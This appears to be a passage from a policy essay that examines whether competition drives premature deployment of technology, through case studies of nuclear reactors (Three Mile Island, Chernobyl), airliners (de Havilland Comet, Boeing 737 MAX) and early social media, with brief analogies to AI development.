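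This approach relies more on understanding how a treatment works because there are too few patients to learn much from a trial. That is reasonable when doctors can identify the exact fault and check that they have corrected it. The argument for suppressing extra heartbeats was less direct, and it took a trial of about 1,500 people to show that the treatment was killing patients. If a gene-editing treatment causes slow or unexpected harm, doctors may have only a handful of patients to observe. BioSpace's *Busy FDA gives rare disease sector complementary pathways, unanswered questions* reports that the FDA's draft does not specify what companies would have to do after approval.

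## Nuclear reactors in the United States and the Soviet Union

If market competition causes premature deployment, the same technology should reach users more slowly where there is no market. Nuclear power offers a rough test. In the 1960s and 1970s, American manufacturers competed to sell large reactors to electricity companies, while Soviet ministries built theirs under a state plan. Both countries put reactors into service before understanding how they could fail, and both had a serious accident.

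A reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms. Each split releases neutrons, particles that can split more atoms, and operators control this chain reaction with rods that absorb neutrons. Inserting the rods stops the chain reaction, but radioactive material in the fuel keeps producing heat, which can melt the fuel if it is not cooled. Just after shutdown, this decay heat is 6–7% of full power, or about 200 megawatts in a reactor that makes 3,000 megawatts of heat.

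### A race between governments

The American government wanted nuclear power more urgently than American companies did. In 1953 Thomas Murray, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), warned of a "nuclear power race" with the Soviet Union, much as some officials now speak of an AI race. The next year Congress opened the technology to private companies and told the AEC both to promote the new industry and to protect the public from its hazards.

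*A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), an official history, describes how these duties conflicted. In 1956 a group of companies applied to build an advanced type of reactor within 30 miles of Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's expert advisers thought there was too little information to show that it would be safe there. The AEC granted a construction permit anyway, on condition that the companies answer the safety questions before starting the reactor. One commissioner admitted that the AEC would not ordinarily do this, but said that waiting might delay a very important programme. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, without a serious release of radioactivity.

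### Fixed-price reactors

Competition between manufacturers became intense in 1963, when General Electric offered to build the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey for a fixed $66 million. This was a "turnkey" contract, meaning the buyer would only have to turn a key to start the plant. General Electric underbid Westinghouse and the makers of coal-fired plants. It expected to lose money but hoped to persuade other utilities to buy reactors. Westinghouse soon offered similar terms.

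The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Industry Innovation Pathway Study* (2017) counts 14 turnkey plants and reports that both companies lost heavily on them but became leaders of the industry. Southern Alliance for Clean Energy's *Do You Hear That?* cites a consultants' estimate that losses on 13 early plants exceeded $1 billion. Devanney, in *Where did the turnkey contracts go*, argues that the manufacturers accepted losses to win profitable fuel contracts. On any of these accounts, the manufacturers were paying to be early, as the first of the four steps in the argument about competition would predict.

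U.S. utilities ordered 4 reactors in 1965, 20 in 1966 and 31 in 1967. Companies had experience running units that produced up to about 200 megawatts of electricity, but many of the new orders were for 800 to 1,100 megawatts. When the 515-megawatt Oyster Creek reactor started in 1969, the Atomic Energy Commission had already issued construction permits for 38 larger reactors.

Most of the utilities had local monopolies, so they were not competing with each other for customers. They wanted cheaper electricity from bigger plants, and nuclear power spared them the cost of cleaning up coal smoke. Manufacturers had been scaling up coal plants since the early 1950s, at first with good results. The AEC's safety staff could not keep up. Between 1965 and 1970 the staff grew by about 50% and its caseload by about 600%, so each employee had more than four times as much work.

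### The dispute over emergency cooling

Each American reactor sat inside a containment building, a strong shell meant to hold in radioactive material if all other safeguards failed. But larger reactors produced more decay heat, and manufacturers had not enlarged the buildings to match. In 1967 an AEC task force concluded that melting fuel could break through the containment if a reactor lost its cooling water and the emergency cooling also failed. Public safety now depended heavily on emergency cooling, which nobody had tested at a realistic scale.

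The AEC had been planning such a test since the early 1960s, in a small reactor called LOFT. The project repeatedly fell behind schedule, and the AEC moved money from it to a new type of reactor it wanted to develop. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers preparing for LOFT tested emergency cooling on an electrically heated model of a reactor core. Steam pressure blocked the emergency cooling water, and about 90% of it flowed out through the break that had caused the leak.

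The model was 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches for a real core, and differed in other ways too. The result therefore did not prove that real systems would fail, but it cast doubt on the methods engineers used to predict how those systems would behave. The AEC tried to keep the result from the public and even from the congressional committee that supervised the agency, because it feared licensing delays and a loss of support for its new reactor.

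In June 1971 the AEC issued interim rules that could force some plants to run at lower power. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, called the rules inadequate, and some scientists at the AEC's own laboratories shared its doubts. Public hearings in 1972 and 1973 lasted 135 days and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript. The AEC then made small but important changes to the rules. In 1974 Congress split up the AEC and gave its safety work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

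Researchers did not run LOFT's first major test with nuclear fuel until December 1978, when utilities were already operating about 70 reactors. The emergency cooling worked better than the researchers had predicted.

### Three Mile Island

Less than four months later, the emergency cooling at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania started correctly, but the operators turned most of it off. The plant kept its cooling water under high pressure so that it could get very hot without boiling. In Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *An extremely small malfunction and then something terrible happened* (1979), John Kemeny, who led the official inquiry, compares this to a pressure cooker. A tank called the pressurizer, which held part water and part steam, kept the pressure steady. The accident, on 28 March 1979, went as follows:

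1. Pumps that helped to carry heat away from the reactor stopped. The pressure rose, a relief valve on the pressurizer opened, and the control rods shut down the chain reaction.
2. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open. An indicator in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close.
3. As water escaped, the pressure fell and the emergency pumps started.
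4. The operators saw the water level in the pressurizer rise and thought that the whole system was too full. In fact, steam was forming elsewhere and pushing water into the pressurizer. They cut the emergency flow to a trickle.
5. The top of the core lost its water, and about half of the core melted.

According to Three Mile Island Alert's *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, the valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes, and the reactor lost over a third of its cooling water in the first 100 minutes. The containment building held, and very little radioactivity escaped. Walker and Wellock report that studies over two decades found no increase in cancer that researchers could attribute to the accident.

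The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island blamed human, institutional and mechanical failures, and found that poor training had left the operators unprepared. Regulators and companies had assumed that a serious loss of water would probably start with a break in a large pipe. They had spent years arguing about that kind of accident and had given much less attention to small leaks.

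The operators could have learned from another plant. On 24 September 1977, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Derivan, who was the shift supervisor there, writes in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* that the event began almost exactly like the one at Three Mile Island. The Davis-Besse reactor suffered little harm because it had been running at low power and his crew found the leak after about 20 minutes. In early 1978, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed both reactors, urged the company to warn utilities against turning off emergency cooling too soon. The company had not done so when the Three Mile Island accident happened.

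### Why the utilities inspected each other

After the accident, the utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants and help train their staff. Its inspection teams include experienced people on loan from other utilities. INPO grades each plant confidentially, and chief executives have to explain poor results to their peers. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies* attributes some of INPO's methods to the nuclear navy, which supplied its first chief executive.

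Each utility had a reason to care about the others' safety, because an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) quotes an industry executive as saying "we sink or swim together". Utilities also lost little by helping each other, because most of them sold electricity in separate areas. The New York garages, by contrast, could lose customers to nearby garages if they were strict.

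In a presentation at CISAC, a research centre at Stanford, former INPO head James Ellis listed insurance rates among the reasons for INPO's success. A utility that INPO grades poorly may have to pay more for insurance. This resembles the arrangement at Hartford, the boiler insurer, except that the utilities themselves run INPO, which inspects them.

Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* presents INPO as a surprising success of self-regulation. American plants did become safer, but the NRC deserves some of the credit because it also demanded better training and stationed at least two inspectors at every site. Peer pressure has also failed at times. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel on top of the reactor, leaving only a lining about three-eighths of an inch thick. The owner had persuaded the NRC to let it postpone an inspection so that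 the plant could keep running. Japan's utilities also had a shared interest in safety, but *Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Economics Post Fukushima* lists the failure of voluntary self-regulation among the problems behind the 2011 Fukushima accident.

### The Price-Anderson cap on liability

Companies already knew in the 1950s that one nuclear accident could ruin them. A government laboratory estimated in 1957 that the worst accident it considered could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. Private insurers would cover only $60 million per reactor. General Electric told Congress that it would stop work on a plant near Chicago unless the government provided more insurance.

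The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 added $500 million of government cover to the $60 million already available and limited the industry's total liability to the combined $560 million. Walker and Wellock note that this limit was rather arbitrary, because nobody could reliably estimate the damage an accident would cause. The Act guaranteed victims some compensation, but its main purpose was to encourage companies to build reactors.

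A simple example shows why critics thought the 1957 liability terms would weaken the incentive to take care. Suppose a precaution costs $100,000 a year and reduces the yearly chance of a $7 billion accident by 1 in 10,000. It prevents an average of $700,000 in damage a year, so it is well worth having. But under those terms, the owner and its insurers would lose only the first $60 million in claims and the plant itself. For a plant worth $66 million, the price of Oyster Creek, the precaution would save them $12,600 a year.

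Reason's *Insuring Nuclear Safety* proposed repealing the Act and abolishing the NRC so that insurers would set safety standards. AIER's *Nuclear Power* (2026) argues that markets should determine both insurance and safety. Repeal would probably have increased the incentive to take care, but by less than the example suggests, because a bankrupt company can pay no more than it owns. It might also have ended the industry. That would have been the right result if the risk exceeded the benefits, but nobody knew the risk well enough to say.

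Devanney defends a later version of the arrangement. In 1975 Congress began replacing the government's share with a levy that all reactor owners would owe after a major accident at any plant. Devanney argues that this made the utilities each other's insurers and so led them to create INPO. But in 1979 the levy was at most $5 million per reactor, while cleaning up Three Mile Island cost its owners and others about $1 billion. Fear that the public would turn against nuclear power was probably the stronger motive. The levy has since grown much larger, and with private insurance it now provides about $16 billion of cover.

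### How a Soviet reactor could speed up

The Soviet Union's Chernobyl plant used a reactor called the RBMK. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) later examined the reactor's faults in detail in *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), usually known as INSAG-7, which also reprinted a 1991 report by a Soviet commission.

Slow neutrons split uranium more easily than fast ones. American reactors use water both to slow the neutrons and to carry away heat, so if the water boils away, the chain reaction tends to die down. In the Soviet RBMK, graphite blocks slow the neutrons. The water mainly carries away heat, but it also absorbs some neutrons. If the water turns to steam, it absorbs fewer neutrons while the graphite keeps slowing them, so the chain reaction speeds up and produces more heat and steam. Engineers call this effect a positive void coefficient, where "voids" are the steam bubbles.

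The effect could be very strong. Well under 1% of neutrons appear with a short delay after an atom splits, and this delay makes a reactor controllable. A change that boosts the chain reaction by more than the delayed share can multiply the power many times within a second. Losing all the water would have slowed the reaction if the fuel was fresh, but with fuel that had been in use for some time, it would have given a boost of four to five times the delayed share.

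The control rods had a separate fault. Each rod had a length of graphite below the section that absorbed neutrons. When an operator pulled a rod fully out, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. When the rod went back in, the graphite pushed this water out. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction at the bottom of the core sped up before the absorbing section could slow it down. The rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in.

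This was dangerous mainly when nearly all the control rods were out. The rules required a reserve equivalent to at least 15 rods inside the core. The Soviet commission cited calculations that an emergency shutdown with a reserve of only 7 rods would speed up the reaction for the first eight seconds.

### What the Soviet designers knew

In September 1966 the Soviet government approved a plan for 8 gigawatts of RBMK plants, more than a year before officials approved the reactor's technical design. Planners compared three types of reactor for Chernobyl and rated the RBMK worst on engineering and cost, but they chose it in 1969 because its equipment was easier to obtain.

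An early draft of the design had 68 emergency rods and absorbing sections that covered the full height of the core. The version the ministries built had shorter absorbing sections and, at first, only 21 emergency rods. The commission traced the strong void effect to a wish to get more energy from each load of fuel. It also found that the designers had planned the emergency system around keeping the electricity supply steady rather than around safety, its proper purpose. Economy and output could therefore displace safety even without market competition.

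Several events before the accident revealed the faults:

- *1975.* An accident at the Leningrad plant damaged a reactor and released radioactivity. Officials blamed a manufacturing defect. The next year, experts recommended work on a faster shutdown system, but the designers did not carry it out, and the people running other RBMK plants did not learn the real cause.
- *1980.* The institute that designed the reactor listed conditions that made it less stable, including too small a reserve of rods in the core.
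- *1982.* Fuel failed in another reactor at Chernobyl, which again pointed to weaknesses in the design and in how staff ran it.
- *1983.* Tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania, and on the Chernobyl reactor that later exploded, showed that inserting the rods could speed up the reaction. The chief designer told other plants about the effect and promised changes, but did not make them. Nor did the plants adopt his suggested limits on withdrawing rods.

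The designers therefore hid some facts but also failed to understand how serious they were. According to the IAEA, many people thought the conditions in which the rods became dangerous would never occur. The operators believed the reserve of 15 rods was there to keep power even across the core, and nobody had told them how much the reserve affected the danger from steam. Regulation was also weak. Until 1984 the committee that supervised nuclear safety belonged to the ministry responsible for the reactor's design, a closer tie than the one between the AEC's two duties.

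### The Chernobyl accident

On 25 April 1986, staff at Chernobyl began testing whether a slowing turbine could run the cooling pumps during a power failure. They should have completed this test before the reactor entered regular service in 1983. The regional grid needed electricity, so they kept the reactor at half power for about 11 extra hours. At reduced power, xenon gas builds up in the fuel and absorbs neutrons.

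When the operators reduced power again, it fell almost to zero. They pulled out nearly all the rods but could raise the power to only 200 megawatts of heat. The test called for at least 700, but they started it anyway. As the turbine slowed, so did the pumps, and more of the water turned to steam. At 1:23 a.m. an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button. Within seconds the power surged and explosions destroyed the reactor, which had no containment building of the American kind. About 30 workers and firefighters died within months. Fallout later caused thousands of cases of thyroid cancer, mainly in people who had been children at the time.

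The IAEA was not certain what started the surge, but thought the rods had probably contributed decisively. It still criticized the operators for changing the test on the spot. In *Why INSAG has still got it wrong* (1995), Anatoly Dyatlov, the engineer in charge that night, rejected parts of this account, including its description of how the cooling water behaved. He had gone to prison over the accident and had good reason to defend himself, but the dispute does not affect the evidence that the rods were faulty.

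In August 1986, Soviet scientists told foreign experts in Vienna that the operators were mostly to blame, and did not mention the fault in the rods. Yet reports to the Soviet government's inquiry had identified design defects by early June, and engineers were already planning changes to the other RBMK reactors, including extra absorbers and a rule that rods must always stay partly inside the core. Nuclear Engineering International describes how Western nuclear experts endorsed the emphasis on human error while reassuring the public about their own reactors. This emphasis suited them too, since it made the accident seem less relevant to plants elsewhere.

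### Comparing the market with the plan

Haste and concealment can occur without market competition. Soviet reactor designers had no competing companies and could not lose customers, but production targets gave officials a reason to hurry, and secrecy helped them hide faults. Rivalry between states had a similar effect on the US Atomic Energy Commission before American companies were competing seriously. Market competition later added to the haste in the United States, where a price war between General Electric and Westinghouse helped to sell large reactors faster than anyone could gain experience with them.

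The comparison is also imperfect. AIER argues that government played the dominant part in American nuclear power, and the AEC's subsidies and the Price-Anderson Act support this. One major accident in each country cannot show which system took greater risks. Much of the difference in harm is due to the containment building at Three Mile Island. The American regulator had required containment, and the competing manufacturers had not enlarged it to suit their bigger reactors.

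The two countries differed most clearly after their accidents. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island delivered its report on 30 October 1979, seven months after the accident, and its members answered questions in Congress. The Soviet commission's report came out five years after Chernobyl, when the political system was already opening up. American openness probably depended more on Congress, the courts and the press than on the market. The AEC had tried to hide its cooling tests, and outside critics helped force the public hearings.

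Britain had similar institutions, but they did not prevent secrecy. In October 1957 a fire broke out at Windscale, a state-owned reactor that made material for nuclear weapons, while its staff were under pressure to supply the British hydrogen bomb programme. The prime minister, Harold Macmillan, withheld the inquiry's full report because he feared it would damage nuclear cooperation with the United States. The government did not release it until 1988.

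## Airliners: competition with strong safety incentives, and the Boeing 737 MAX

Aircraft makers have competed at least as hard as the reactor manufacturers of the 1960s, yet flying has become very safe. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torres of MIT estimated in 2024 that airline passengers worldwide had about a 1 in 350,000 chance of dying each time they boarded a plane in 1968–77, and about 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22. This is the strongest evidence against the claim that competition leads firms to deploy technologies before they understand them.

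Airline accidents have become rare, even in a fairly bad year like 2025. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights that year. Eight were fatal, and 394 people on board died, up from 244 in 2024. More than half of those deaths came from a mid-air collision in Washington and the crash of an Air India jet, according to Atlas Magazine's *IATA* (2026). IATA's head, quoted in Connecting Travel, said there was one fatal accident for every 5.6 million flights from 2021 to 2025. At that rate, someone who took a flight every day would go about 15,000 years, on average, before being in a fatal accident. But progress has slowed. IATA puts the rate of all accidents at 1.27 per million flights over the past five years, barely below the ten-year average of 1.31.

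### Why safety pays

Airliner crashes make headlines within hours, so a dangerous airliner cannot stay on sale for decades with its harm unmeasured, as leaded petrol did. Most of the victims are paying customers or crew. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, notes that a careless airline may have to charge lower fares, offer higher wages and pay more for insurance. But this works only if passengers, employees and insurers can tell which airlines are careless, which is difficult for passengers because they cannot inspect the engines.

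Regulators make up for some of this ignorance. A regulator must certify an airliner's design before the manufacturer can put it into service. In the United States, that regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Its rules do not allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe. Engineers must also show that a catastrophic combination of failures is extremely improbable, which usually means a chance of less than one in a billion per hour of flight.

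When a plane does crash, investigators look for the cause in order to prevent another accident rather than to assign blame. Under international rules, the country where it crashed normally leads the investigation, and the countries that designed and built the plane can take part. American investigators work for the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which is independent of the FAA. Investigators publish their findings, so every manufacturer can learn from a rival's accident.

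Airlines also learn from close calls. In 1974 a TWA jet approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing 92 people. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots did not receive the warning. In 1976 NASA began running a confidential system that collects reports of close calls from the whole industry. The FAA generally waives penalties for pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation, so they have less reason to hide it.

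### The de Havilland Comet

De Havilland, a British manufacturer, won the race to put a jet airliner into service. Its Comet began carrying passengers in May 1952, more than six years before Boeing's 707. The Comet flew high, so its cabin had to hold air at a much greater pressure than the air outside. The cabin stretched slightly on each flight and relaxed after landing. Repeated stretching can make a small crack grow until the metal breaks, a process called fatigue.

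Engineers had known about metal fatigue since the nineteenth century, when it broke railway axles, but they had little experience of it in pressurized cabins. De Havilland tested a section of the Comet's cabin, which survived more than 15,000 pressure cycles. But engineers had already used the same section for a strength test at about twice the normal pressure. That overload had permanently stretched the metal around the windows, which happened to make it more resistant to fatigue. Comets in service had not undergone this overload, so the test greatly overstated how long they would last.

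In January 1954 a Comet broke up near the Italian island of Elba after about 1,290 flights, killing 35 people. The state-owned airline BOAC stopped flying its Comets. Engineers did not know the cause but modified the planes to address every cause they thought possible, and flights resumed in March. Two weeks later another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21 people, and the government withdrew the Comet's certificate.

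Government scientists then put a whole Comet cabin in a tank and pumped water in and out of it to imitate flights. Like the steamboat inspectors, they used water to avoid an explosion. The cabin failed after the equivalent of 3,057 flights, with a crack that started at the corner of an opening. Wreckage recovered from the sea near Elba also showed metal fatigue.

The Comet inquiry took place in public, unlike the 1957 Windscale inquiry. Boeing and Douglas gained by arriving later, because they were still developing their own jets and could use the Comet findings for free. De Havilland lost its lead because it had been first. Its redesigned Comet started flying across the Atlantic in October 1958, three weeks before the 707, but the larger 707 sold far better.

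The Comet case only partly supports the claim about competition. De Havilland had tested the cabin more than the rules required, and the inquiry did not blame it for negligence. A fatigue test on a fresh cabin would probably have revealed the danger, but de Havilland did not know that its test was misleading. A clearer example of haste is that a government-owned airline put the Comet back into service without knowing why one had broken up.

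### Airline profits and accidents

Until 1978, the American government controlled airlines' fares and routes. According to Rose, economists argued that airlines therefore competed on service rather than price. Critics feared that competing on price would make airlines spend less on safety. In *Making Sense of the Airline Safety Debate*, McKenzie quotes the lawyer Paul Stephen Dempsey, who claimed in 1990 that this had happened.

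Rose examined whether airlines had more accidents when they were less profitable, using records of 35 American airlines from 1957 to 1986. She modelled accidents as random events whose average number in a year was

departures × e^(a + b × profit margin + other factors).

The other factors included the length of an airline's flights, its experience and the calendar year. The profit margin was operating profit as a share of revenue in the previous year, so that the effect of profits on accidents was not confused with the effect of accidents on profits.

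Her main estimate of b was −0.969, so an airline whose margin rose by 7.6 percentage points would expect about 7% fewer accidents, for example 3.17 per million departures instead of 3.42. The estimate was imprecise, with a 95% range from about 14% fewer accidents to a slight increase. The effect was larger and clearer when Rose compared each airline with its own average, which makes it less likely that competent managers simply produced both higher profits and fewer accidents.

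The link seemed strongest among smaller airlines. Rose found no clear effect on accidents at the largest ones, and suggested the FAA may have watched them more closely. So competition might reduce safety if it lowered the profits of weaker airlines. But accident risk did not rise after 1978. In one version of Rose's model, it fell by about 7% a year from 1957 to 1986, or more than 85% in total.

Later research complicates the connection between profits and safety. A study of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007, described by BYU, found that they were safest when their finances were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. Managers may be most tempted to save money on safety when they are close to a financial target.

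### Boeing's response to the A320neo

Boeing and Airbus make most of the world's large airliners, so each watches the other closely. In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its A320 with new engines, and promised up to 15% better fuel efficiency. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, describes Boeing's response.

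In January 2011 the head of Boeing's airliner business told employees that he did not expect to put new engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s. He preferred to build a new plane. That spring, according to the New York Times, the head of American Airlines told Boeing's chief executive that his airline was about to order hundreds of Airbus planes. Boeing then decided to put new engines on the 737 after all. In July American ordered 260 planes from Airbus and agreed to buy 200 from Boeing, half of them 737s with new engines. An industry analyst estimated that updating the 737 would cost about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new plane.

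Boeing also promised airlines that pilots who already flew the 737 would not need simulator training to fly the updated plane, which it called the 737 MAX. In December 2011 it agreed to cut Southwest Airlines' price by at least $1 million per plane if the FAA required such training. Southwest eventually had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the agreement could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million.

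### One sensor and a late change to the software

The MAX's engines were larger than the old ones and sat in a different position, which changed how the plane handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to compensate. It worked as follows:

1. A sensor on the side of the plane measured the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The plane had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.
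2. If the angle looked too steep, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.
3. The pilots could reverse this with a switch. But if the sensor still showed too steep an angle, MCAS activated again a few seconds later.

In the original design, MCAS worked only at high speed, moved the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees and also needed a signal from a second type of sensor. In March 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, removed the need for that second signal and let it move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees at a time. The committee found that Boeing did not then repeat its analysis of what would happen if parts of the system failed.

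Boeing accepted a single sensor because it did not classify a false activation as potentially catastrophic. It assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds, using a procedure they already knew. Yet in a simulator in 2012, one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds and called the result "catastrophic". In 2019 the NTSB found that Boeing's simulator tests had left out the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off. Including them would have cost very little compared with developing an airliner.

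Boeing's engineers had designed MCAS and understood how it worked, but the company did not understand how pilots would behave when the software went wrong. Boeing's knowledge was also scattered through the company. The chief project engineer who approved the 2016 change told the committee that he had not known about the single sensor, the repeated activations or the ten-second test.

### What regulators and pilots were told

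Boeing had commercial reasons to make MCAS seem unimportant. According to the minutes of a June 2013 meeting, emphasizing it as a new function might mean "a greater certification and training impact". Employees planned to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system.

Hours after Boeing approved the more powerful version of MCAS in March 2016, its chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA to let the company leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know that Boeing had made the system more powerful. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two decisions.

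Many pilots also had no warning when the two sensors disagreed. This alert was supposed to be standard, but because of a software error it worked only on planes with an optional display, which more than 80% of the fleet lacked. Boeing discovered the error in August 2017, three months after the MAX entered service. The company planned to wait until 2020 to fix it, and did not tell airlines or the FAA about it until after the first crash.

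### The two crashes

On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air crew in Indonesia struggled with a MAX whose nose kept dropping because of a faulty replacement sensor. A third pilot, travelling in a spare seat, realized that they could switch off the power to the stabilizer, and they landed safely. The captain reported several warnings but did not mention switching off the stabilizer's power. The next day, with a different crew, MCAS pushed the same plane's nose down more than 20 times before it crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

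Indonesian investigators listed nine factors that contributed to the crash of Lion Air Flight 610. According to Molloy's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019), their report treated Boeing as the catalyst for the disaster but found that other factors were also necessary. DW's *Indonesia blames 'design flaws' for Lion Air crash* (2019) includes poor pilot training among the contributing factors.

Boeing told airlines about MCAS in November 2018 and began working on new software. In December, an FAA analysis estimated that without a fix, the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the planes keep flying because it expected the fix to arrive soon and thought reminding pilots of the emergency procedure would control the risk until then.

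On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after taking off from Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board and bringing the death toll from the two MAX crashes to 346. A sensor had again triggered MCAS. The crew cut the power to the stabilizer, as Boeing had advised, but the plane was flying too fast for them to move the stabilizer by hand. They apparently turned the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

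The investigators disagreed about the crew's part in the accident. The NTSB concluded that a bird had probably broken the sensor, and pointed out that Boeing had described MCAS to airlines four months before the accident. The French investigation agency, BEA (2023), said that it and the NTSB had asked the Ethiopian investigators for a better analysis of the crew's performance. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that some of those involved gave the crew's performance more weight than the design. But pilot error does not excuse the design, because Boeing had relied on pilots to react correctly within seconds.

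### Competition, management or delegation

Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, initially defended how the company had designed and certified the MAX, and said that pilots had not fully followed its procedures. But in October 2019 he told Congress that Boeing had made mistakes. Boeing and the FAA maintained that the certification had complied with the rules, as an internal FAA review had concluded between the two crashes. If they were right, complying with the rules was not enough to make the plane safe.

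The committee put competition with Airbus first among its themes, but it also blamed Boeing's management. Current and former employees told it that finance had displaced engineering after Boeing merged with a rival, McDonnell Douglas, in 1997. From 2013 to 2019 Boeing spent $43.1 billion buying back its own shares, enough to cover the estimated cost of developing a new airliner four times over, so it could have afforded more testing despite the competition. Airbus faced the same competition and did not have a similar pair of crashes.

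Delegated certification, in which the FAA lets a manufacturer's employees approve parts of a design on its behalf, was also partly to blame. At least four of these employees knew about the ten-second test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In a 2016 survey of the Boeing employees who did this work, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure. Independent evaluators inside AI companies could face similar pressure if the companies controlled their pay or careers.

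But the FAA also delegated certification work to manufacturers while flying was becoming safer, and European regulators rely on manufacturers in a similar way. In 2019 the head of the FAA estimated that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. In January 2020 an expert panel appointed by the Department of Transportation judged the certification system effective overall but recommended improvements.

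These explanations are compatible. Competition gave Boeing a reason to hurry and to promise airlines that they could avoid simulator training. Boeing's managers chose how to respond, and delegation made it easier to keep information from the FAA. Without the A320neo, Boeing might have built a new plane, but that could also have had dangerous faults, as the new 787 did when battery fires grounded it in 2013.

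The externality in the third of the four steps is a weaker explanation here, because the crashes also badly hurt Boeing. By January 2020 they had cost it nearly $19 billion, far more than it had saved by not designing a new plane. But Boeing rewarded managers for speed before it bore those costs. In 2016, more than two years before the first crash, it gave the chief project engineer restricted stock for keeping to the schedule.

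Competition weakened safeguards such as certification, pilot training and the manual, which depended on Boeing disclosing inconvenient information. The safeguards outside Boeing's control worked better. Investigators identified the role of MCAS soon after the first crash, although the FAA did not ground the plane. After the second crash, China, the European Union and Canada grounded it before the FAA did. The worldwide grounding lasted 20 months, according to Flightradar24's *Ethiopian ET302 final report released, NTSB and BEA issue comments*.

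### Penalties and new rules

When the FAA cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020, it required that MCAS compare readings from both sensors and that pilots train in a simulator. The next month Congress passed a law requiring manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems like MCAS. The law also gave the agency more control over the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf and banned managers from interfering with their work.

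In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to avoid prosecution for conspiring to defraud the government, and admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Most of the money was compensation for airlines, $500 million was for the victims' families, and about $244 million was a fine. Prosecutors said that senior managers had not facilitated the deception. In 2022 a jury acquitted the former chief technical pilot, the only person prosecutors charged.

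In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight because workers had not put back the bolts that held it. Nobody died. The FAA limited production to 38 MAX planes a month, and the Justice Department decided Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the deal. In 2025 the department agreed to drop the prosecution in return for about $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and spending on safety. The judge dismissed the case that November, although he thought the new agreement did too little to hold Boeing accountable.

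By then the FAA had begun to trust Boeing with more of its own inspections. In 2019 the agency had stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificate for each new MAX. In September 2025 it began letting Boeing issue those certificates again every other week, with FAA inspectors issuing them in the weeks between.

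## Social media

If a social media app makes its users slightly more depressed, the harm is much harder to notice than a plane crash, because people become depressed for many other reasons. Facebook launched at Harvard in February 2004, and no law required it to check for such effects. More than half the world's people now use social media, and researchers still disagree about how much harm it does.

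### Network effects

Social media services have network effects, meaning that a service becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. Suppose someone has 100 friends, 60 on one service and 40 on another, and the value of a service is its quality multiplied by the number of friends on it. The smaller service must then be one and a half times as good to be worth as much. If the split becomes 90 to 10, it must be nine times as good. An early lead therefore tends to grow, and a company that stops to study its product may never catch up.

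Facebook opened to a few colleges at a time, partly because it had few servers and partly so that its users would know each other offline (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin 2022, *Social Media and Mental Health*). By September 2005, about 85% of students at colleges with access had a profile.

A network can still lose such a lead, since people can use several apps at once. MySpace, once the largest network, lost its users to Facebook. In 2012 Facebook noticed that its number of teenage users was falling, and that year it bought Instagram for $1 billion. Wells, Horwitz and Seetharaman (2021) report in *Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls, Company Documents Show* that by 2016 the company was telling employees to focus on winning a race for teenagers against apps such as Snapchat.

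### Why a small trial is not enough

Network effects also make social media hard to test. If researchers give a new app to ten students out of a thousand, the app will be nearly empty and the students will have little use for it. If researchers pay ten students to quit an app that everyone uses, those students will miss out on whatever their friends arrange there. Neither trial shows what happens to a whole college when an app arrives.

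Trials that rely on volunteers can also mislead. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) points out that the first people to join a platform usually like it, while many later users join only because their friends have. A trial among early users would probably make the product look good.

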